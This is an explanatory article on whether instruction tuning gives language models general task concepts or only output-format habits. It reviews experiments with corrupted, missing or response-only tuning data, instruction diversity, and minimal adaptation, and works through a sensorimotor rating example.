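# Do instruction-tuned models learn task concepts or only surface patterns?

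## What instruction tuning is, and two accounts of what it teaches

In instruction tuning, developers take a language model that has learned only to predict text and train it further on requests paired with good answers. Afterwards, the model will usually answer a question, translate a sentence or sort film reviews into positive and negative when asked, even if the training pairs contained no request of that kind. Some researchers think this works because the training gives the model a general grasp of tasks, while others think it mostly teaches the model which sort of output goes with which sort of prompt.

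### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128 thousand tokens. In this vocabulary, "picture" is a single token and "picnic" is two, "pic" and "nic" (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025, *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*). Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During training, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (hundreds of billions of numbers in the largest models) to make the token that comes next in the training text more probable. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

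A model with only this training is a base model. It continues any text it is given, whether or not the text is a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong base model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. The model already had the fact, but it hadn't learned to give the answer and stop.

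Instruction tuning supplies that habit, at the least. Its data consist of prompts and desired responses, and the sets vary enormously in size. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, worked with three common ones: LIMA, with about 1,000 carefully chosen pairs, Alpaca-Cleaned, with 52,000 pairs that an older OpenAI model wrote, and Tülu-v2, with 326,000. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the standard procedure scores it only on the tokens of the response. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

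L = −(1/N) · Σ log P(rⱼ | prompt, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

where rⱼ is the j-th token of a response, P is the probability that the model gives it after reading the prompt and the earlier response tokens, the sum runs over all responses in the data, and N is the total number of response tokens. The prompt affects the prediction, but the model gets no credit for predicting the prompt.

This choice is a convention, and it may be a poor one. Chatterjee and colleagues tuned five models on each of the three datasets with different weights on prompt and response tokens. The standard setting did not give the best average score for any of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset. To explain the scores, they hypothesise that full weight on the responses encourages a model to memorise common response patterns.

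Most current models go through further training stages. Lambert describes preference tuning, which trains on human judgements of which answer is better, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. He sees instruction tuning as having a more modest role, which is to teach format and provide a basis for following instructions.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, describe the usual two-stage test of whether a tuned model has learned anything general. The model first trains on one collection of tasks, each with a written definition and some worked examples, and then attempts tasks left out of that collection. TK-Instruct, the model they studied most closely, had 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks. Tuned models did much better than untuned ones in such tests, and many people took this as proof that the models had learned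 to follow instructions.

### One verb and two explanations

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose that a researcher tunes a model to rate, from 0 to 5, how much a word involves the foot. *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) reports a large set of sensorimotor norms, which are average human ratings of how strongly people experience a word through each sense and through actions of each part of the body. The question for body parts read "To what extent do you experience WORD by performing an action with the", followed by options such as "foot/leg" and "hand/arm". For "kick", "foot/leg" received the highest rating of any body part. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) turned this task into a prompt that told a language model to reply with only a number from 0 to 5. In the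 simplified case here, the training data cover only the foot, English words and this rating prompt, and the target for "kick" is 5.

Suppose that before tuning, the model gives the token "5" a probability of 0.2 after the "kick" prompt. The loss on this item is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Training raises the probability to 0.9, and the loss falls to about 0.1. The weights could produce this drop by encoding something like "this action uses the leg and foot", or by tying the string "kick", inside this particular template, to the digit 5. The loss depends only on the probability of the digit, so a low loss is equally good evidence for either explanation.

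One account is that instruction tuning gives the model a task concept, meaning an internal representation of a task or category that holds across wordings and formats, applies to new cases and causally shapes the output. Kumar (2026) takes a strong form of this view in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* He writes that tuning adjusts the parameters so that the model "interprets the instruction", and he compares the tuned model to an adult who can play a new board game after reading its rules. His paper is a position paper, and its evidence is tuned models' success on unseen tasks.

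The rival account is surface alignment, in which the model matches its outputs to the wording, format or label set of the prompts without representing the task concept. Kung and Peng favour this account for the models they tested. They think the models' gains may come largely from learning what an answer should look like and then guessing.

Both accounts assume that the important learning happens during tuning, but it may happen earlier. Pretraining includes a great deal of text about kicking, so a base model may have the concept before the first instruction pair, and tuning may only make it usable on request. Kung and Peng acknowledge, as a limitation of their work, that pretrained models may already have some understanding of instructions, which they did not study. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the more general claim that knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining,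 while later training mainly selects a format for using them.

Some results support this view. Chatterjee and colleagues found that in many cases training on the prompts alone, with no weight on the responses, made a model better at following instructions than its base version. Such training never rewards a right answer, so the model is very unlikely to have gained the skill by learning to map requests to answers. In *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, Trott (2024) asked GPT-4 to rate words in 448 short sentences, with instructions close to those for human raters and no tuning on ratings. Its foot and leg ratings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the human ones, where 1 means the same order. This shows that a model can have much of this knowledge without training on ratings. But GPT-4 had been through OpenAI's own instruction training, so the result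 doesn't show how much of the knowledge a pure base model could express.

### Memorisation, transfer and grounding

Discussions of "real understanding" in language models often run several properties together, and the "kick" case helps to pull them apart.

Memorisation means answering from stored training items or associations instead of working the answer out from the input. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that many papers use the word more narrowly, for outputs that resemble specific training examples. A model that outputs 5 for "kick" because that pair was in its tuning data has memorised the item. Surface alignment doesn't require memorisation, since a model might have forgotten every individual rating and still have learned that such prompts call for a single digit, usually a low one. A model with a sound concept of foot actions may also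 have memorised the rating for "kick". *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write code, concludes that memorisation and generalisation lie on a spectrum and that one model can do more of either depending on the task.

Transfer is improvement on concepts, formats, languages or tasks that were absent from the tuning data. If the model rates "stomp" at 5 after tuning but would have done so before, nothing has transferred. It also matters how different the test is from the training data. *MatheMagic* (2025) reports experiments on Qwen2.5 7B, a fairly small open model, using arithmetic with altered rules. The researchers tested the model on new problems under rules it had trained on, on other rules after training on a single one, and on one rule after training on eight others. They found that tuning did not give the model a general ability to work out arithmetic rules, and concluded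 that it had memorised superficial patterns. That result covers one small model and one kind of task, but the design is good because success on new problems under old rules would have looked like learning if the researchers had tested nothing else.

Grounding connects a word to what it refers to, such as perception, movement or sensor data, and not only to other words. People seem to have such a connection for "kick". Lynott and colleagues cite experiments in which magnetic stimulation of the brain's leg area helped people recognise leg words such as "kick" relative to hand words such as "pick", while stimulation of the hand area had the opposite effect. A model trained on text has no body, but it learns from sentences written by people who do. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) argues that if language use carries sensorimotor information, one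 should be able to recover it from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words according to the words that appear near them. According to *Words that make SENSE* (2026), earlier studies had found correlations between embeddings and sensorimotor information, although often on small sets of words.

*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* compares twelve language models on how well they predict people's judgements of whether two uses of an ambiguous word are related, as with "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Adding human sensorimotor ratings improved the predictions for all twelve, so text seems to contain much, though not all, of what people know about bodies. But a task concept does not require grounding. A model could learn from text alone to represent foot actions in a way that works for new verbs and formats, just as someone blind from birth can sort colour words into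 warm and cool.

### What each account predicts

The researcher now takes the model tuned on foot ratings and changes one thing at a time. The accounts lead to different expectations.

| What changes | Tuning taught a task concept | Surface alignment | The concept came from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| New verb: "stomp" | High rating, more reliably than before tuning | A valid number, with little relation to the verb | High rating; the base model gives one too after a few sample ratings |
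| Untrained body part: the hand, for "kick" | Low rating, while "throw" gets a high one | Still 5, as for the foot | Low rating, as from the base model with samples |
| Another language: Dutch "schoppen" | About the same as "kick" | A number, but no gain in accuracy | Right if pretraining included enough Dutch |
| A question: "Which body part do you kick with?" | "The foot", more often than before tuning | No gain, or a stray number | "The foot", about as often as before tuning |
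| Renamed label: 0 now means "greatly" | 0 | Still 5 | 0, if the base model could already follow a redefined scale |

Some rows are more informative than others. A new verb is the weakest test, because among thousands of trained words it will nearly always have a close neighbour. A model could give "stomp" the number it learned for "stamp" without any general concept of feet. The hand is a harder test, but a model that failed it could still have a real concept that covers only feet. Failure on the plain question is also ambiguous, because heavy training on ratings may make a model so likely to produce digits that it gives one even when it represents the right answer internally.

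Renaming the labels is the sharpest of these tests because the habit and the task then lead to different answers. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a version of it for models in pretraining. The researchers took eight standard datasets for sorting texts by sentiment or topic and swapped the labels in the prompt's examples, so that, for instance, positive texts were labelled "negative". The models often switched between the familiar labels and the new ones. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, small models kept to the familiar labels, while large ones often followed the examples. Some ability to follow renamed labels can therefore exist before instruction tuning, so a tuned model that passes the test in the last row of the table may have learned to do so in pretraining.

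### Why good scores on new tasks do not settle it

A task-concept account and a pretraining account predict nearly the same scores after tuning. Their predictions differ only in how those scores compare with the model's scores before tuning. That comparison has to be fair, because a base model that rambles after the "kick" prompt may do well once the prompt contains three sample ratings.

Base models in the strict sense are also getting harder to find. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an open model family. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens came a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion more, in which the developers deliberately included instruction data to prepare for later tuning. The released Olmo 3 Base has therefore already been trained on instructions with answers. Wu and colleagues use "base model" for GPT-4o-mini, a finished chat model,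 so their before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of training on ratings and cannot show what instruction tuning as a whole contributes.

A separate problem is that a held-out task may be new in content but use a familiar answer format, such as choosing one label from a short list, as hundreds of training tasks did. An untuned model loses points for answering in the wrong form. Tuning recovers those points without teaching the model anything more about the task. Kung and Peng tested this with a baseline that picks at random among the permitted labels. It scored about as well as a model tuned on very few examples per task.

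The model may also have seen the test items in training. The Lancaster norms, which rate 39,707 words, have been free to download since 2019, so a model could give the correct rating for "stomp" by recalling the published table. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that they could recall the items accurately, understood the scoring schemes and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. Conde and colleagues write that when a company keeps its training data private, contamination makes a model's real capabilities extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to evaluate. With open releases such as Olmo 3, outsiders can at least search the training data for the test items.

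Scores alone therefore can't distinguish between several explanations, and many researchers have turned to studying what happens inside the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in the text to another, so the computation at the end of the prompt can use "foot" and "kick" from earlier in the text. The rest of the layer transforms each position's list separately. An activation is the set of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position. Activations change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which stay the same across prompts. The last layer's activation at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

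If the tuned model has a task concept for foot actions, some pattern in these activations should recur when the prompt is in Dutch or is phrased as a question, and changing the pattern should change the answer. Researchers can make such changes. For example, they can build function vectors from the outputs of attention heads and add them to a model's activations to make it perform a task.

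## Training with empty, false or missing instructions

Researchers can test what a model learns from its training data by corrupting part of the data and training again. If a model tuned on meaningless instructions handles new tasks as well as one tuned on proper instructions, the meaning of the instructions contributed little to the tuning.

Earlier studies had tried this with short prompts. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) trained models on small numbers of examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They placed each pair of sentences in a template that described the task, contained irrelevant text, or asked for a different task, such as judging whether the sentiment was positive. Models trained with irrelevant templates did as well as models trained with proper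 descriptions, however many examples they had. Models trained with templates that asked for a different task did significantly worse when they had between 8 and 128 examples.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) altered the worked examples in a prompt instead. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, performance barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Performance depended more on whether the examples showed the set of possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that how much wrong labels reduce performance depends on the prompt template and the size of the model.

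### Simplified definitions and false examples

Kung and Peng applied the idea to instruction tuning. They tuned a 770-million-parameter version of T5 on NatInst-V2, a collection of more than 800 English tasks with written definitions, correct examples and incorrect examples. They simplified the definitions by cutting everything except the permitted outputs. For example, in one task the model reads a short story with two possible middle sentences and picks the one that makes the story incoherent. The simplified definition is "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with free-text answers, such as titles, they removed the whole definition. In a separate experiment, they kept the definitions but trained on false examples, which had the right kind of output but the wrong answer.

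They scored classification tasks by exact match, the share of outputs identical to the reference answer. For free text, and for overall scores, they used ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit for shared words. It rests on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has C words, the model's output has m words and the reference has n, then

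precision = C/m, recall = C/n, and ROUGE-L = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

One task in the collection asks for corrections to faulty sentences, such as "The car's wheel are loose." The reference answer changes "are" to "is". A model that copies the faulty sentence matches four of the five words in the reference, so its precision and recall are both 0.8. Its ROUGE-L is therefore 80 on the usual 100-point scale, while its exact match is 0. A model can thus get a high ROUGE-L score by producing text of the right kind without doing the task.

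Untuned T5 had an overall ROUGE-L of 22. Tuning raised this to 46, even with simplified definitions or false examples. Simplified definitions gave almost the same results as the originals on both classification and free-text tasks. False examples did about as well as true ones with up to 50 training items per task, but true examples did slightly better with 200.

On the classification tasks, Kung and Peng's random guesser, which picks from the permitted labels, matched the reference 42.6% of the time. Untuned T5 scored 12.78%, which rose to 43% after training on one item per task. (The 30% in the paper's abstract is the approximate gain over the untuned model.) This training also raised the share of outputs that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%. Dividing the score by that share gives a rough accuracy among validly formatted answers of 47% before tuning and 44% after. The untuned model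 may have answered in the right form mainly on easier items, so these two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are no evidence that this small amount of tuning improved the model's judgement.

With more data, at 200 items per task, the model scored 52%, better than guessing. Kung and Peng also examined T0, another instruction-tuned model. It scored 34%, below the random guesser, because about a third of its answers weren't permitted labels. When they restricted its output to those labels, it scored 51%. They do not report a result for untuned T5 under the same restriction, which would have shown how much of this ability existed before tuning.

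In both experiments, Kung and Peng's training prompts still contained accurate information about the task. The prompts with simplified definitions included two correct worked examples, from which a model can often infer the task, and the prompts with false examples included the full definition. When Kung and Peng put false examples in the prompts at test time, scores fell for every model, most of all on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". The models were using the content of these examples to answer, even though the content of the training examples had made little difference.

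### Larger models and more of the definition

One objection is that these models were small and old. Kung and Peng tested no model above 7 billion parameters, which they list as a limitation. When they tuned LLaMA-7B on the same tasks, simplified definitions lowered exact match from 59.2% to 56.6% and ROUGE-L by about 3 points.

In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) give better evidence that model size matters. They used the same collection and sorted the content of every definition into eight categories, such as input descriptions, lists of labels and explanations of the labels. They then removed categories and retrained, always with two worked examples in the prompt. A T5 model with 770 million parameters reached a ROUGE-L of 47.6 on held-out tasks with full definitions and 43.6 with none. A T5 with 3 billion parameters scored 53.6 and 44.3, so the definitions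 raised the larger model's score by more than twice as much.

Label information accounted for most of this benefit. Without it, the larger model scored 43.9, no better than with no definition. Removing every description of the input lowered that model's score by only 2 points, and the smaller model improved. Yin and colleagues also tested removing the lists of labels and the explanations of what each label means separately. On classification tasks whose labels had appeared in training, removing the lists changed nothing, while removing the explanations lowered the score by 13 points. On tasks with new labels, the losses were 16 points for the lists and 6 for the explanations. The effect of the lists looks like more evidence for surface alignment, since a list of labels is a matter of output format. But a model that had learned only to produce "yes" or "no" would not need to know what "yes"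 stands for in a particular task. The explanations often name the labels too, so some of the 13 points may reflect lost format information, but probably not all of them.

In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) changed the definitions only at test time. They used T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters, tuned on the same collection. When they substituted the definition of a randomly chosen task, exact match on natural language inference fell from 40% to about 1% without worked examples, and from 47% to 28% with two correct examples in the prompt. The tuned models clearly responded to definitions, but a wrong definition usually asks for a different kind of output, so a model that took only the format from it would also fail. Shuffling the words of the right definition is more informative because every label name stays in the prompt. This cut the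 score without examples to 9%, so the models must have done more with a definition than pick out label names.

Newer models are still sensitive to form. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 instruction-tuned models on very simple instructions about labelled options. The models failed to follow them consistently when the label format changed, and they also failed when the options had labels but no content. Three worked examples helped 15 of the 20 models, though unevenly. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes a more direct test for small models, with instructions that ask for something other than the usual answer to a familiar input.

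### Tuning without instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced every instruction in LIMA's 1,030 training pairs with an empty string and trained base models to predict the responses. They therefore trained on P(response) instead of the usual P(response | prompt). This could teach a model what good responses look like, but not which request each one answers. In a blog post about the paper, Hewitt recalls expecting the result to be a nonsense model.

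Hewitt and colleagues measured the result with AlpacaEval, a set of varied requests on which another language model judges which of two responses is better, with a correction for length. They compared each model with the same base model tuned on LIMA in the normal way, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. They also tuned models on single narrow tasks, and in one case, without any training, they combined the base model with three hand-written rules.

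| What the model received | Llama-2-7B, wins | OLMo-7B, wins |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 1,030 varied responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems, with titles as prompts | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 374 requests for Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
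| No tuning, three rules | 24.4% | – |

Models trained on responses alone came fairly close to normally tuned ones. Two controls rule out simple explanations for this result. The training format marked the user's and assistant's turns with meaningful tags, which might have hinted at the relation between request and answer. With the neutral tags "A" and "B", the Llama model still won 41.8% of the time. Some LIMA responses also begin by restating the question, which could have revealed the instructions during training. After GPT-4 identified and rewrote 99 of these responses, the OLMo model won 43.3% of the time.

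Training on a single task gave weaker but stranger results. A model tuned only on mathematics problems explained in ordinary prose how US states got their names. Its answer contained mistakes (it attributed Georgia's name to a "King of Georgia"), and such answers often ended with the four hash signs and a number that mark the solution in the mathematics data. When a request resembled a school mathematics problem, the model kept to the format of its training data. The exception was the model tuned on chess games, which answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games have such predictable openings.

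### Why so little training is enough

These results make sense if the base model already has a good idea of which response belongs to which request. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with random pairs from the Alpaca data, checking how often

P(response | instruction) > P(other response | instruction),

where the other response is a good answer to a different instruction. Llama-2-7B ranked the right response higher 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after normal tuning. For OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Chance is 50%.

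A base model can have this ability and still never answer a question, because it may give some other kind of text a higher probability than any answer. Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe, and the base model gives a weight of 1,000 to another request, such as one for a cake recipe, 10 to a tiramisu recipe, and 1 to a good answer on a different subject. The model will write another request. Training on responses makes answer-like text more probable in general. If it multiplies the weights of both answers by 1,000, the three weights become 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000, and the model writes the tiramisu recipe. The tiramisu recipe is ten times as likely as the wrong answer both before and after training.

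Ordinary instruction tuning seems to leave much of the model's ranking in place too. Chatterjee and colleagues found that it barely changed the average probability of the right response given the prompt, while prompts became less probable. Large changes at a few tokens, such as the first word or the marker that ends the response, could change the model's behaviour a lot while barely affecting the average over a long response. Hewitt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a base model would already make 77.7% of the token choices in a desirable response.

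Their three rules show how simple the remaining changes can be. At each step, the combined system computes

P(w | x) = P_base(w | x) · P_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where w is a possible next token, x is the text so far and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The rules assign scores, and a score of s multiplies a token's weight by eˢ. One rule raises the score of the end marker steadily, from 0 at the start to 15 after 250 tokens. After 100 tokens the score is 6, which makes ending about 400 times as likely relative to the other options. Another rule subtracts 1.5 from every token that the response has already used, which cuts its weight to about 22% and discourages repetition. The last changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it penalises "I", which the base model often used to start an unnecessary refusal, and favours the exclamation mark.

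Llama-2-7B with these rules won 24.4% of its comparisons. Removing the end-marker rule lowered this to 10.4%, removing the repetition rule lowered it to 14.3%, and removing the fixed changes lowered it to 16.3%. The answers were often poor, and Hewitt doubts that tuning on a single task teaches a model these particular rules. But the rules contain nothing about recipes, history or any other task, so everything relevant in the answers came from the base model.

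This is strong evidence against the view that instruction tuning teaches task concepts, at least for the everyday requests in AlpacaEval. A model tuned without instructions could not have learned from tuning which answers fit which requests, yet it did nearly as well as one tuned with them. Normal tuning kept a small advantage, so the instructions contributed something. Hewitt and colleagues couldn't rule out that Llama-2, like Olmo 3 Base, had already been trained on instruction data, so they also tested OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included any. The results were similar.

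The results leave open whether the base model has task concepts, because shared vocabulary would be enough to pass the ranking test in many cases. A tiramisu recipe mentions tiramisu, and a random answer to another request doesn't. Asked "Which body part do you kick with?", a model could also prefer "the foot" to a paragraph about tax law without knowing what feet do. Preferring "the foot" to "the hand" would be better evidence of task concepts.

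*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) examines a more demanding ability, following objects through a story. It compares OLMo 2 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning improved accuracy on explicit questions about the story by up to 52.4 percentage points. On an implicit measure, which did not require the model to answer questions, tuning brought no improvement and sometimes did harm. The 1-billion-parameter model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Tuning had mostly taught the models to report what they could already track, although the explicit scores alone would suggest that it had taught them to keep track of objects.

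### How much the training pairs depend on their instructions

Training on responses alone may work partly because many tuning sets contain instructions that hardly affect the right output. If a training item consists of a passage and a one-sentence statement of its main point, the instruction might have been to summarise the passage or to answer a question about it. *Task-Specificity Score* measures this dependence item by item. Its authors, Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, compare the true instruction I with K other instructions that someone might plausibly give for the same input X. For an output Y, the score is

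TSS = log [ P(Y | I, X) / ((1/K) · Σ P(Y | Iₖ, X)) ].

Each item had four alternative instructions, which a larger model wrote without seeing the output. If the output has a probability of 0.08 under the true instruction and 0.08, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01 under the alternatives, the average for the alternatives is 0.04 and the score is log(0.08/0.04), or about 0.7. A score of 0 means the output is no more likely under the true instruction than under the alternatives on average. This comparison is harder than the ranking test because the input stays the same and a shared topic is a much weaker clue.

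Kadasi and colleagues do not report what share of items score near 0, so their work doesn't show how much of a tuning set could do without its instructions. Their evidence is indirect. They scored three public datasets (Alpaca, Dolly-15K and a 20-category subset of Natural Instructions), kept the items that depended most on their instructions, and tuned three models of about a billion parameters or less on them. They also tried a variant of the score that uses harder alternatives and rewards fluent outputs. With 5% of the data, the best selection method beat a random 5% in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, and in all eight the best method was based on task specificity.

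The average gain was only 0.7 points on the sum of four benchmark scores, or less than 0.2 points per benchmark. Even this is somewhat inflated, because Kadasi and colleagues took the best of several methods each time and included random selection among them, so the gain could never be negative. The largest effect came from Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, where selecting 45% of the data by the variant score gave a total of 147.3, against 141.2 for a random 45% and 139.4 for the whole set. In this case, more than half of the items could be dropped without lowering the total, and the choice of which to keep mattered.

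What the selected items taught is less clear, because the four benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense through multiple-choice questions and don't directly measure whether a model follows instructions. In three of the nine combinations, the model tuned on the full dataset had a lower total score than the untuned model. The study supports the claim that public tuning sets contain many items of little use, and it offers a way to look for items that don't need their instructions. It does not show that removing those items makes a model better at using instructions.

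### Training in which transfer does appear

All the experiments so far used models pretrained on enormous amounts of text, so any success on a new task might come from pretraining. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) avoids this problem by training small models from scratch on string rewriting. Each instruction is a rule such as "aa → bac". Given the string "caaba", the model has to replace the first "aa" and produce "cbacba". Because the researchers generated every training example, they knew which rules were new to the model. Random guessing is also very unlikely to produce the right string.

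The training set stayed at one million examples while the number of different rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never applied unseen rules correctly, even though they saw thousands of examples of each training rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The change was abrupt, at around 400 rules. In another version, some rules didn't apply to the string, and the correct response was to return it unchanged. Models trained on only a few rules copied the input every time, a case of surface alignment. Models trained on more than about 400 learned to check whether a rule applied and to carry it out if it did.

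The variety of the rules mattered as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues trained some models only on rules with a regular structure, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"). These models could apply new rules of the same kind but scored zero on less regular ones. Models trained on a mix of repeated letters, repeated patterns and mirrored patterns could handle rules outside all three groups if they had seen enough rules.

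Instruction training can therefore create a new general ability. How general it is depends on how one counts tasks. Every rule is a find-and-replace operation, so one could say the model learned one task with a thousand different settings. The skill also had gaps. A model trained on 1,000 rules, with strings in which the target appeared just once, was right only 41% of the time when the target could appear up to 20 times. Training on strings with varying numbers of targets raised that to 94%.

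The effect of variety also appears in pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the harder task of replacing a word in a sentence and then encrypting the new word by shifting its letters. With few different instructions in training, it solved only the cases where nothing needed replacing, and it improved as the instructions became more varied. In *Only-IF* (2024), the same three researchers tuned Mistral-7B to apply algebraic rules such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) to long expressions, where a might stand for 2x + 5. They picked a task that the model did badly before tuning, with or without examples in the prompt. With the number of training items fixed at 50,000, a greater variety of rules made the model more accurate on rules outside the training set. This is evidence of transfer that prompting the base model could not have produced.

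Later training stages may add to such transfer. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports experiments on chains of string operations, again with known training data. After supervised tuning on chains of three operations, reinforcement learning substantially improved the models' accuracy on combinations that appeared in neither stage. A study that stops at instruction tuning may therefore underestimate how far a fully trained model can generalise.

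Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, studied tasks that require knowing what words mean, unlike string rewriting, where the instruction spells out the operation. They trained a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, on 50 simple tasks of the kind psychologists use. In one task, the network sees two stimuli at different angles and has to respond in the direction of the stronger one. In a related task, it has to choose the weaker. A separate language model with fixed weights turned each written instruction into a list of numbers for the network. They trained the network on 45 tasks at a time and tested it on its first exposure to the other five.

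The best network averaged 83% correct on tasks it had never performed. A network given an arbitrary code for each task instead of language scored 39%, which reflects behavior common to all the tasks, such as withholding a response until the signal to respond. A network given a hand-made code for the structure of the tasks scored 88%. When the researchers swapped the instructions of two untrained tasks, the best networks lost the most accuracy, so they were relying on the instructions and not on cues in the stimuli. In a harder test that left several tasks from the same family out of training, the best networks still scored about 71%.

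Word matching explains part of this. A network given only word counts for each instruction scored 64% on new tasks, close to the 68% of one using the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. The word "stronger" or "weaker" in an instruction is already a strong hint. The best results, 19 points above word counts, came from language models trained to represent the meaning of whole sentences, so the gain probably depends on more than vocabulary. The networks could also recombine what they had learned. Riveland and Pouget took the instruction codes for three trained tasks and computed a code for a fourth by adding and subtracting them, much as "weakest light" minus "strongest light" plus "strongest sound" might give "weakest sound". Networks trained with language did far better on such codes than the network without it, which scored 60%.

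In this system, each part of the ability can be roughly traced to its source. The network learned from the 45 training tasks how to act on stimuli, while the relations between instructions came mostly from the language model's earlier training. When Riveland and Pouget also trained the language model's last layers on the tasks, the best network improved from 83% to 86%.

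## How much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model

If tuning mostly makes a base model's existing abilities available, it should need to add very little to the model. Researchers have looked for the minimum by tuning on fewer examples, by changing fewer parameters, and by changing none and writing a better prompt instead. A 2026 paper compares all three approaches by the number of bits each needs to make a pretrained model do a task well.

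### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model gains nearly all of its abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, their term for the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that if this is true, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

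Zhou and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, and asked crowd workers to compare its answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. The workers rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model tuned on the much larger Alpaca set. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45% to 76%. When the researchers gave a smaller model up to 16 times as many examples from a single source, its ratings stopped improving.

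A pretrained model can also be adapted by training very few numbers. A common method, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million trained numbers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used a version of LoRA with only 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, and a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters solved 91% of GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), the method reuses the same few numbers throughout the network, as coefficients for fixed random matrices. However, they used reinforcement learning. Training on written solutions, which is closer to instruction tuning, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

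Prompting can also achieve much of what tuning does. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, gave base models some general instructions and three sample exchanges. On 1,000 varied requests, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat their tuned versions. The paper also found that 77.7% of the tokens in responses by Llama-2's chat version (the figure Hewitt and colleagues cite) were the base model's top-ranked token, and 92.2% were among its top three. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank". This comparison somewhat overstates the base model's ability, because at each position the base model sees everything the chat model has written so far. An early "Thank you for asking!" may be what leads the base model to answer at all.

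### Measuring adaptation in bits

A thousand examples, 13 numbers and a three-example prompt are all small, but they are hard to compare. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues convert them into a common unit by treating each as part of a computer program (*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ICML, 2026).

They define a task T by its possible inputs, its possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a scoring function S. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and S gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The score of a program P is its average result on inputs x drawn from the distribution:

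score(P) = E[ S(x, P(x)) ].

The complexity of the task at performance d is the length of the shortest program that scores at least d:

C(T, d) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ d }.

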